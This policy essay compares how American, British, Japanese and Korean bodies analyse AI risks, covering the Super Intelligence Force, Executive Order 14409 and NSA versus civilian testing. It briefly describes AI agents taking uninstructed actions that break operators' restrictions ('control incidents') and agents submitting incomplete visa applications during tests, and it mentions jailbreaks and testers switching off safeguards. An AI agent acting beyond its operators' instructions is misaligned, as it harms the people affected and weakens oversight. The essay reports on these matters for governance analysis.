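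Pressure to agree then removes information. In the example, the president reads that his cabinet recommends a short delay, but not that the agency thought 45 days too few or that the dispute depended on a test nobody had run. A paper without disagreement is easier to approve, and officials who have spent five weeks negotiating a sentence do not want to reopen it. Under President Dwight Eisenhower, the board that prepared papers for the NSC printed unresolved disagreements in parallel columns, a simple form of the structured dissent that some intelligence agencies practise.

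A neutral secretariat can make such habits normal. In 1987 a commission on the Iran-Contra affair, in which NSC staff had secretly helped to sell weapons to Iran, recommended that the national security adviser present every department's view fairly and leave operations to others. Brent Scowcroft, one of its three members, became national security adviser two years later and set up the committee system that most presidents have used since. But a secretariat that treats all views fairly can still pass on a bad one, because when two departments disagree about a model, its staff may not be able to tell which ran the better test.

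Analysts who work for the council itself could read both test reports, notice the difference in users during the first week, and commission the missing test while there was still time to run it. They could also give the president their own estimate alongside the departments' estimates. This only helps if the analysts do not depend on a department for their next job and the national security adviser cannot quietly leave out their page.

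### American AI councils from 2023 to 2025

President Joe Biden created the White House AI Council through an executive order on 30 October 2023. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, chaired the council, which brought together more than two dozen heads of departments and White House offices. Its main job was to see that agencies carried out the order on time. By the end of January 2024, the administration had announced that agencies had finished every task due within 90 days, according to *PCAST*, a chronology of Biden's AI initiatives. A council is good at supervising deadlines because its staff can count finished tasks, but they have a harder time judging whether an agency did a task well.

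The council's mandate was to promote AI as well as make it safe. The order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and aimed to attract AI talent and encourage competition. In September 2024 the White House held a meeting on American leadership in AI infrastructure and launched a task force on AI data centres that Reed's office helped to lead (White House, 2024). The officials who coordinated AI safety across the government were therefore also helping companies build data centres faster.

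A national security memorandum of October 2024 gave agencies more specific assignments. It made the US AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for voluntary testing of companies' models. It required the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' ability to attack computers, and made the Energy Department responsible for nuclear and radiological dangers. Assigning the tests to agencies that already had experts made up for the council's lack of testers. The memorandum also required the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Many of its deadlines fell after the change of president.

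Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, and the AI council ended with it. Three days later he signed a new order (reproduced by CustomsMobile) that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave White House advisers, including his special adviser on AI, 180 days to draft an action plan. From then until October 2026, the United States relied mainly on those advisers to coordinate AI policy, without a dedicated council of departments.

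### The leaders and aims of the Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it is to coordinate federal efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

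Clayton argues that leading the world reduces risk, particularly from America's adversaries. "Not being first increases the identified, and unidentified, risks", he said, according to Townhall (2026). The argument is strong for some dangers, such as a hostile state attacking American networks with much better hacking models than the United States has. It is weak for accidents, because the country that first builds a model its developers cannot control will be the first to face the consequences. An analyst working under this aim could easily report a foreign threat, but would find it awkward to report that the safest course was to slow an American company down.

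The leaders run organisations with different interests in AI. Michael's has the clearest conflict of interest. He is responsible for keeping the armed forces at the forefront of innovation, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, and the Pentagon is a large buyer of AI. The intelligence agencies Clayton oversees also buy AI. Clayton now has a promotional role as the president's AI czar as well, since *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes him as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

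Kupor's agency has no general duty to promote AI, but it recruits technologists to bring AI into government. He was formerly a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in technology companies. Ferguson's commission is a regulator, so it has the least reason to favour good news about AI, but since the Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026 the president can dismiss him at will. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, where CAISI tests models.

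*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) names Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as other members. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. With members of this rank, the Force can make departments answer its questions, which CAISSI cannot do. But these members have wide responsibilities and little time, so the people who write their papers will have a great deal of influence.

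### The charter and the risk report

N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"* gives the fullest account of the charter, based on a copy that POLITICO obtained. The Force is to recommend ways for the government and companies to prepare for AI threats to finance, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services, with special attention to biosecurity and water supplies. It must also write a report on AI's risks, covering cybersecurity, threats to civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the effects of excessive regulation. In this account, the charter does not require a matching study of the effects of too little regulation, though a report on risks would cover some of them.

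According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the Force adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period. That period ends on 12 February 2027, but Wiles may extend it or transfer the Force's functions to another agency. An official who expects the group to close in February has little reason to begin a long study, and companies can wait for its successor.

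Clayton divided the work among the leaders. Michael runs a committee on reporting and response, Kupor one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson one on law enforcement and responsibility, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead a working group on the White House Accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as a one-page voluntary commitment by six AI companies to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations.

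The Force assigned the risk analysis to the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology (PCAST) rather than to a testing unit. It commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and what it calls "model control and accountability". CNA reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar until March, will lead a risk study, probably this one. He was also due to co-chair PCAST with Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, according to Particle News' *Trump names tech titans to science advisory council focused on AI*.

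PCAST's membership is a serious weakness. According to OnMSFT, its first members include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the investor Marc Andreessen. Huang and Su sell the chips that AI companies need, and Zuckerberg's company builds frontier models. A report that recommended slower development or stricter testing could cost all of them money. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025) presents the council as a means of securing American leadership in technology, a purpose that also discourages such recommendations.

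There is a reasonable case for consulting these people, because they know what their companies can build and a report that ignored them might contain basic mistakes. Fear of foreign hackers could also lead them to favour more security. But they could give evidence to independent authors, who would then decide what to believe. The Force could still ask CAISSI or the National Security Agency to check the report's technical claims and publish any disagreement.

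### Incident reports and enforcement

The Force's most concrete task is to set up a system, which Michael is to design, for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards). The leaders have warned companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" will not be tolerated (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). In an early case, Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. Clayton said that the government had told the company to help the affected organisations repair their systems, and that the Force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026).

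A good reporting system would give analysts a record of near-accidents, which they badly need to estimate how often things go wrong. The Force cannot create a legal duty to report because, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, it has no statutory authority. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the charter asks for stronger responses under existing powers, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that new laws or rules were not discussed at the first meeting. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Those agencies can act when a company breaks an existing law, but reporting an embarrassing test result late may not break any law.

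On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and serve as the department's main contact with the Force. Under its founding memorandum, the task force will also advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation", according to the National Law Review (2026). It may ask prosecutors to notify it before they open investigations or bring charges. Such notice could stop two offices from pursuing the same company in incompatible ways, but it could also slow investigations and give a company's lawyers another place to object.

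Democrats have questioned whether the Force can last. Lori Trahan, the representative who helped to write the FRONTIER Act, said it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. The defence act for 2026 put another AI committee into law, though only inside the Pentagon. This AI Futures Steering Committee is responsible for both evaluating and adopting AI, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*. The secretary of defence cannot abolish it as easily as Wiles can close the Force, but its members must judge systems they are also supposed to bring into use.

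### Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom

Japan and South Korea have AI councils at the top of government that mainly aim to promote AI. Britain's National Security Council has a security mandate but handles AI as one subject among many.

| Council | Chair | Legal basis | Mandate | Where technical evidence can come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US White House AI Council, 2023–2025 | Deputy chief of staff | Executive order | Promotion and security | US AI Safety Institute and other agencies |
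| US Super Intelligence Force, since 2026 | Director of national intelligence | Presidential charter | Promotion and security | PCAST, security agencies and CAISSI |
| Japan's AI Strategic Headquarters | Prime minister | AI Promotion Act of 2025 | Mainly promotion | AI institute under the industry ministry |
| South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee | President | Decree, then the AI Basic Act | Mainly promotion | AI institute in a public laboratory |
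| UK National Security Council | Prime minister | None | Security | Intelligence agencies, National Cyber Security Centre and AISI |

Japan's headquarters consists of the whole cabinet. Under the 2025 Act, it prepares a national plan for developing and using AI. The government can investigate harmful uses and give companies guidance, but the Act contains no fines. The prime minister also chairs a separate National Security Council, which has its own secretariat. The prime minister could refer a dangerous model to that council, but an official would first have to recognise it as a national security matter. A model that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people would probably stay with the headquarters, which mainly promotes wider use of AI.

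South Korea's committee brings ministers together with experts from universities and companies. President Lee Jae-myung relaunched it in September 2025 as part of his plan to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. It works on research, investment, data centres and removing rules that hold companies back, as well as policy on AI that could seriously affect people's lives or rights. Security experts can speak inside the committee through its defence and security group, but this is one of several groups, and the others have different aims.

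David Cameron created Britain's National Security Council in 2010 without legislation. The prime minister chairs it, senior ministers are members, and the heads of the intelligence agencies attend when needed. Its secretariat is in the Cabinet Office, which since July 2026 has also housed AISI and a Taskforce with a remit to promote AI. The council's security mandate makes it a natural place to bring warnings about AI, but wars and terrorist attacks also take up time in its meetings. Burnham's planned cabinet committee on AI could give the subject more time.

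### The case for a dedicated AI security council

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that advised Congress and the president, proposed a permanent Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House before its final report in 2021. Biden did not create the council, which the vice president would have chaired and a new presidential assistant would have managed. Defense Daily's *AI Commission Begins Deliberating Final Report, Keeps Recommendation For White House Leadership* explains that it was meant to fill gaps between the National Security Council and other White House offices. As the name suggests, its main purpose was to win a technological competition.

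In April 2024 four senators, led by Mitt Romney, suggested several bodies that could oversee extreme risks from AI. One was a committee of agencies modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign takeovers of American companies. The Treasury chairs that committee and generally welcomes foreign investment, so it faces the same conflict as an AI council. Congress partly solved the problem by separating analysis from the vote. The director of national intelligence must assess the threat from each deal, normally within 30 days, but has no vote or policy role on the committee. In the Super Intelligence Force, by contrast, one official both chairs the group and pursues its aim of keeping the American lead in AI.

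The closest American model for a council with its own analysts is the Financial Stability Oversight Council, whose members include the treasury secretary and the heads of financial regulators. Congress created it after the 2008 financial crisis, along with an Office of Financial Research to serve it. The office can demand data from financial companies. Its director has a six-year term, and fees from large financial firms pay for its work, so its funding does not depend on an annual vote in Congress. But the office is part of the Treasury, and despite these legal protections, the first Trump administration cut its budget and staff sharply.

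An AI security council built on these examples would have the advantage of meeting regularly, even when no model was in the news. Its analysts would remember how earlier predictions had turned out, and they could compare a cyber agency's warning with a health department's on the same scale. They could also examine harms that a national security council tends to leave to others, such as fraud or dangerous medical advice.

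One objection to a new council with 50 testers of its own is that it would have to recruit them from the same small group as AISI, CAISSI and the companies, which could weaken the existing institutes. It would do better with about a dozen analysts who could judge other people's tests and commission new ones, though this number is a guess. Another objection is that every department with an interest in AI growth would want a seat. If the existing security council meets often and has a competent secretariat, adding analysts to it would be cheaper and would avoid disputes over which council is responsible for a problem.

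Neither version protects analysts from the head of government they serve. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had permanent analysts in the Cabinet Office before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but the government still published a dossier on Iraqi weapons that left out important warnings about how thin the intelligence was. Lord Butler's 2004 inquiry recommended that the committee's next chair be someone "demonstrably beyond influence", and therefore probably in their last job.

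## Security-led and civilian analysis: which risks each covers

Lord Butler was writing about intelligence analysts, who read secret material and report to a small circle of officials. Some politicians want such analysts to assess AI as well. In a security-led model, intelligence, defence or cybersecurity agencies lead the analysis and usually classify the results. In a civilian model, a body outside the security services leads, and it can examine commercial products and harms to the public. The United States moved towards the security-led model in June 2026, when Trump let the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which AI models deserve a government review before release. The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects military networks.

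### Four questions about scope

A unit's coverage depends on which harms it studies, which systems it tests, whose interests it protects and who may read its findings. Suppose criminals use a model to imitate relatives' voices and trick pensioners out of their savings. A unit that studies only hacking will not look for this. A unit that tests only the newest models will miss it if the criminals use last year's. A unit whose job is to protect the state may know about the fraud but leave it to the police, and a unit that classifies its findings cannot warn the banks. Any one of these limits is enough to leave the pensioners unprotected, so a long list of harms in a unit's mandate is, by itself, little evidence of broad coverage.

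### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that he had rejected an earlier version in May, hours before a planned signing ceremony, because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. That version included a 90-day review.

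The process starts with a benchmark, a standard set of tasks that officials can give to every model. The order assigned it to the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA, which defends civilian government networks). They had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well models attack computers and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

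The NSA's director then decides which models cross the threshold. He must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but the order does not require him to consult the Commerce Department. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may never see the assessment that put its model over the threshold. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told developers that they could not refuse the label even if they declined the program.

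Trump's AI executive order rules out any mandatory licence. The developer of a covered model can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as power companies that need time to repair their systems. The period ends when these partners receive the model, which may be well before its public release. The government also helps the developer choose the partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use this process against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

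The departments in charge must consult Commerce, through NIST, on the benchmark and the rules for voluntary access, but Commerce has no other role. The text does not mention NIST's testing centre, now CAISI, although the centre had tested frontier models for almost two years.

Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said the process should apply only to a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and not to small upgrades. A rule limited to sudden jumps might miss a model that a fixed threshold would catch, if its gains built up over several small upgrades. If the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, and a company releases a model every two months, each model can complete tasks only about a third longer than the last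 one could. After a year, the company's newest model can complete tasks nearly six times as long.

The order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, and it puts the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs. These measures help the public, but the order covers people only as possible victims of hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists further weaknesses: developers may decline to take part, 30 days may be too short, and hackers may target the agencies because they hold many sensitive details about models. The order also provided no new money.

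### What is public about the August framework

The rules for voluntary access were due on 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that a White House official said they were complete by the deadline, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House did not plan to publish them. They were still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether they allow developers to share models with foreign governments.

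Almost everything else comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. During the review, the government would store a model in a high-security environment and log who used it. Several officials would take part, and no single office would be in charge. In September, Axios added that companies had not been allowed to photograph the final document, which contained no process for reporting incidents to the public.

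The framework excludes open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Criminals can strip the safeguards from such a model, and nobody can recall it, so a test before release would be especially valuable. Testing one after release requires no agreement with the developer. The Commerce centre published an evaluation of this kind in September 2025, covering models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The NSA may want to go further than the framework. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency wants access to every model, though its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

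Critics with different politics doubt that the system is voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that it became compulsory in practice within weeks, when the administration withdrew public access to Fable, an Anthropic model, and apparently asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a few American companies. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reaches a similar conclusion. The Congressional Research Service confirms that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. Companies that know this can happen will find it hard to refuse a request from the NSA, regardless of the order's wording on licences.

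### The American AI Security Act

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House on 10 November 2026 to make the review compulsory. As MeriTalk describes the bill, Commerce would write the regulations in coordination with the Pentagon and the NSA. Before first releasing a covered model or a substantially modified version, the developer would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and the government could extend this once by 30 days. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release.

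If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. This rule would protect companies from endless delay, but could let a dangerous model through if the NSA had too few testers to meet the deadline. When Gottheimer announced the bill in September, he said it was meant to help America "win the race the right way", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

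The bill covers more harms than Trump's order but omits fraud, persuasion and loss of control (when an AI system acts against its operators' instructions and they cannot stop it). It would also give much of the decision to analysts who lose nothing from delay and so have a reason to recommend one more repair. The 60-day limit reduces this problem but does not remove it.

The rival FRONTIER Act would keep authority in a civilian department. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That wording is broad enough to include loss of control. But the commerce secretary would also be responsible for promoting the industry.

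### Eight harms compared

The table shows which of eight harms American and British bodies covered in late 2026, and includes one French example. "Yes" means that a body tests for the harm or studies it directly. "Partly" means that it covers only some cases, or gives guidance but is not known to test models.

| Harm | Security-led bodies | Civilian bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes: the NSA's benchmark; Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Yes: AISI and CAISSI |
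| Biological and chemical weapons | Partly: defence and energy laboratories have experts, but the NSA's benchmark omits these weapons | Yes: AISI and CAISSI |
| Loss of control | Partly: NSA and CISA guidance on incidents during training and testing | Yes: AISI tests for it; CAISSI helped to write the guidance |
| Fraud | Partly: police and intelligence agencies pursue criminals | Partly: AISI studies criminal misuse; the FTC pursues deceptive businesses |
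| Persuasion | Partly: France's Viginum tracks foreign interference online | Yes: AISI runs experiments |
| Harm to users | No | Partly: AISI studies emotional reliance; the FTC has questioned makers of companion chatbots |
| Jobs | No | Partly: statistical offices and labour ministries measure effects after they occur |
| Market concentration | No | Yes: competition authorities, including the FTC |

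Security agencies are strongest where someone intends to attack. When nobody does, as with a chatbot that gives a depressed teenager harmful advice, they have no adversary to investigate and usually no legal mandate. Civilian bodies cover more of the eight harms, but their work is more scattered. A competition authority can examine a merger between AI companies without knowing what their models can do, and AISI doesn't need to know which companies dominate the market to measure a model's persuasiveness. A prime minister who wants to compare all eight harms has to combine reports from bodies that use different methods and may have had no contact with each other.

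A "yes" also doesn't show how deeply a body analyses a risk. AISI and the NSA both test for cyberattacks, but AISI has published its results while the NSA keeps its results secret, so nobody outside government can tell which does it better.

### AISI before and after its change of name

The British institute's history helps show whether a security mandate narrows the work. In 2023 its four priorities were abilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, effects on society, the security of AI systems themselves, and loss of control. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office (the interior ministry) and work more closely with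 the Ministry of Defence's laboratory.

On a strict reading, AISI should then have dropped most of its research on how chatbots affect ordinary people, but it kept a programme on human influence. In December 2025, researchers from AISI, Oxford and other universities published an experiment on political persuasion in *Science*. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models and gave their opinions before and afterwards. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and telling it which tactics to use increased it by as much as 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

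This work is clearly relevant to security because a hostile state could use such a model before an election. Emotional reliance is harder to fit under the new name. In a survey of about 2,000 British adults in AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, a third had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the previous year, and about 4% did so every day. AISI also looked at posts in an online forum for users of AI companions, some of whom described anxiety, low mood and poor sleep when the service failed. The posts cannot show how common these reactions are, since people who miss a chatbot badly are the most likely to write about it. An intelligence agency would be unlikely to have collected this kind of evidence.

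AISI therefore narrowed its work on bias, as announced, but narrowed its work on other social harms much less. One explanation is that "security" can be read broadly. Another is that AISI already employed people who knew how to study persuasion, and ministers did not object. But a broad reading gives the researchers little protection, because no statute requires AISI to study emotional reliance. A minister who disliked a finding about a popular chatbot could end the programme by pointing to the institute's name.

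### The case for security agencies

Security agencies have information that public testers cannot get. An intelligence agency may know that a particular group of hackers has tried to use a model, which hospitals the group has been watching, and how skilled the group is without AI. These facts are directly relevant to estimating the likelihood of harm.

Staff at security-led bodies also have security clearances. American law treats nuclear weapon design information as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone who has never worked for the government. If a model explains how to build part of a bomb, an uncleared tester does not know whether the explanation is correct, and officials are not allowed to tell them. This is why experts from the Energy Department, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, have tested Anthropic's models since 2024. Gottheimer made a broader version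 of this argument in November, when he told an audience that private testers can help developers but lack the clearances and capacity to replace government reviews.

The third advantage is authority. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to repair their systems, and a warning from the NSA gets attention from network operators who might ignore a research institute. But a civilian department can also have authority over AI companies. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June by requiring export licences for Mythos and Fable. This report cites no official document confirming that account, but if it is right, a civilian department already had the power to restrict a model.

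A statement of 2 December 2026 shows a benefit and a drawback of secret analysis. The NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office announced that American developers had recently reported discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages. The agencies had studied the discoveries with the companies and saw no immediate and widespread threat. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, they did not name the affected systems. Naming them could have helped criminals, and a civilian institute might also have withheld the names. But a bank cannot tell from the statement whether its own systems are affected, and independent mathematicians cannot check the agencies' assessment.

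### The case for civilian bodies

Open methods allow outsiders to find mistakes. AISI released its main testing software, Inspect, to the public in 2024, so a researcher who doubts a result can often run a similar test. Nobody outside government can do that with the NSA's benchmark. If its tasks resembled one company's training data, that company's models would look more dangerous than they were, and neither the company nor its rivals could show why. For this reason, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects to accepting claims about AI on "institutional faith".

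Openness has limits, because developers can train a model on published questions and raise its score without changing what it can really do. For DualChem, a chemistry test that CAISSI developed with the company Scale AI, the method and overall findings are public but the test data is secret, so outsiders can criticise the test without developers being able to train on its questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions about procedures that could serve either a legitimate chemist or a poisoner. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered correctly about half the time, and the best scored 67%. The models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. Outsiders may also want to question Scale's independence, since Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49% of the company in 2025.

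Civilian bodies can also study products in the form people use. A chatbot with a memory, a flirtatious persona and millions of teenage users may cause harm that testing the underlying model would not reveal. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they measured the effects of companion chatbots on children. Investigating such effects requires access to customers' complaints and company records, and many people would rightly object to an intelligence agency collecting their conversations with a chatbot.

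Car safety shows what a civilian model can achieve. N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, a report on CAISSI, describes how American officials crash-test cars, share the data with the public and set safety standards. Publishing the data lets buyers compare cars and engineers dispute the results. CAISSI is also a civilian body but has stopped publishing evaluations, so civilian bodies do not automatically work this way.

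### Security agencies as promoters

Security agencies have become large customers for AI. This makes it less plausible that a spy agency has no commercial interest in the technology and can therefore judge it dispassionately, as supporters of the security-led model often assume. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the armed forces to start using the newest models within 30 days of their public release. In his strategy, he judged the risk of moving too slowly to be greater than the risk of imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend.

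Three days after signing Executive Order 14409, Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, to speed up the use of AI in national security. The Congressional Research Service quotes the memorandum's instruction to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". That duty makes the NSA an agency that promotes AI, at least in its own field. CISA also has a small duty to promote AI, because the executive order directs it to expand programmes for AI-enabled defence.

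The Pentagon is a customer for AI, so its interests differ from an industry ministry's. It does not need AI companies to sell more chatbots to the public, and it has good reason to find out whether a model will fail in combat or leak secrets. NSPM-11 requires reliable and controllable systems. The conflict arises over deadlines, for example when testers need six weeks to investigate a strange result but a general in the same department has promised the model to his units in four.

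Spy agencies, unlike industry ministries, also have an interest in leaving software flaws unrepaired, because they use them to break into foreign computers. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows and a tool for exploiting it secret for more than five years, and told Microsoft only after losing control of the tool. Unknown hackers published the tool in April 2017, and the following month criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and health trusts in England. Microsoft had issued a repair by then, but many organisations had not installed it. An AI model that finds thousands of flaws makes the temptation to keep them secret much greater. An agency could accurately report that a model is dangerous and still prefer to leave some of the flaws it finds unrepaired. The Treasury's leadership of the new clearinghouse may help, since a finance ministry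 has more to gain from keeping banks safe than from secret access to foreign ones.

The Pentagon has also been in a dispute with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the NSA would judge. In early 2026 it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lift certain limits on military use of its models. The label stops defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and the company sued. There is no public evidence that the dispute has influenced an NSA assessment, but a secret benchmark would make it difficult for Anthropic to find out.

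### Joint models

In November 2024, the US Commerce Department announced a taskforce to combine security and civilian expertise, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The US AI Safety Institute, a civilian body, would chair it. Its members came from the Defense Department, including the NSA, and from Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories. They were to develop tests together and assess models for nuclear, biological, chemical, cyber and military risks. Each agency would supply classified information and specialists that the institute lacked.

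The taskforce had existed for only two months when Trump returned to office. Little public evidence of its work has appeared since then, and it is unclear how much joint testing it has done. Executive Order 14409 does not mention the taskforce and largely reverses its structure for cyber risks. The civilian institute chaired the taskforce in 2024, with the NSA as a member, but under the order the NSA makes the designation and the institute's parent body advises. The order created no comparable replacement for the taskforce's work on biological and chemical weapons.

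The agencies can still work together without one. On 16 October 2026 CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies to handle control incidents when training or testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that they define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the operator's restrictions. The agencies advise companies to limit agents' access to networks, plan how to shut them down, and preserve the evidence. They also ask companies to report incidents and near misses to both CAISSI and the NSA, and to tell the public where appropriate. The guidance is public and covers a harm that the NSA's benchmark leaves out. However, agencies can agree on general advice more easily than on a verdict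 about one company's model.

Other joint arrangements are planned but not yet operating. The bill that the House Science Committee (2026) approved would let a civilian centre run both classified and unclassified evaluations. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to establish an AI Security Institute, according to LawAI. Although the decision came from a security body, the institute is meant to cooperate with institutes abroad, several of which are civilian.

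A joint unit needs a rule for settling disagreements about secrecy, because otherwise the agency with the most secrets will always prevail. The civilian side could write a public report on every model it tests, with the security agencies' evidence in a classified annex. A security agency could ask to have a passage removed from the public report, but it would have to give its reasons in writing to a cleared official outside both the agency and the civilian side, and the published version would mark each removal. Passages on fraud, emotional reliance and most other harms to the public would rarely need to be removed.

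## How analysts get evidence without depending on the companies

Even officials with security clearances need the company that built a model to give them access to it, and in Britain and the United States the company can usually refuse. The European Commission has been able to enforce demands for information and access since 2 August 2026, and a few American states require companies to report serious accidents. Analysts who rely on a company's consent have a reason to judge it leniently, but that does not prove that any of them have.

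### What analysts need

| Evidence | Why analysts need it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | To measure its abilities themselves | The developer, unless it has published the weights |
| Time before release | To repeat tests and investigate odd results | The developer, which sets the release date |
| A version with safeguards off | A refusal hides what the model can do | The developer |
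| Training information | To find out whether the model has already seen the test questions | The developer |
| Incident reports | To learn how models fail in use and in companies' own tests | The developer, and sometimes the victim |
| Computing power | To run many tests at once | The government for open models, the developer for closed ones |

A closed model runs on its developer's servers. Analysts send it tasks over the internet, so the developer may be able to record the tasks and train its next model on them. More public computing power does not solve this problem. AISI has priority access to British supercomputers, which helps with models that anyone can download, but it cannot run a closed model there without the model's weights.

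Companies can also easily limit how long testers have with a model. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to assess its models from months to days. A few days may be enough to run a standard set of questions, but is rarely enough to find out why a model failed many of them.

### Access by agreement

At the Bletchley summit in 2023, leading AI companies agreed that governments should help test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that several of them had not yet let the British institute do so. Access later improved, but either side can end a voluntary agreement at any time. The 30-day review under Trump's order of June 2026 is also formally voluntary.

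Agreements do have advantages. Officials can negotiate one in months, whereas the EU proposed its AI Act in 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until 2026. A company's engineers may also explain a strange result more freely to a partner than to an investigator who could fine the company. AISI has unusually deep access for a body without legal powers. According to its *Incident Report*, it can switch off the filters that developers use to block hacking, as a "trusted testing partner".

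### AISI's tests of July 2026

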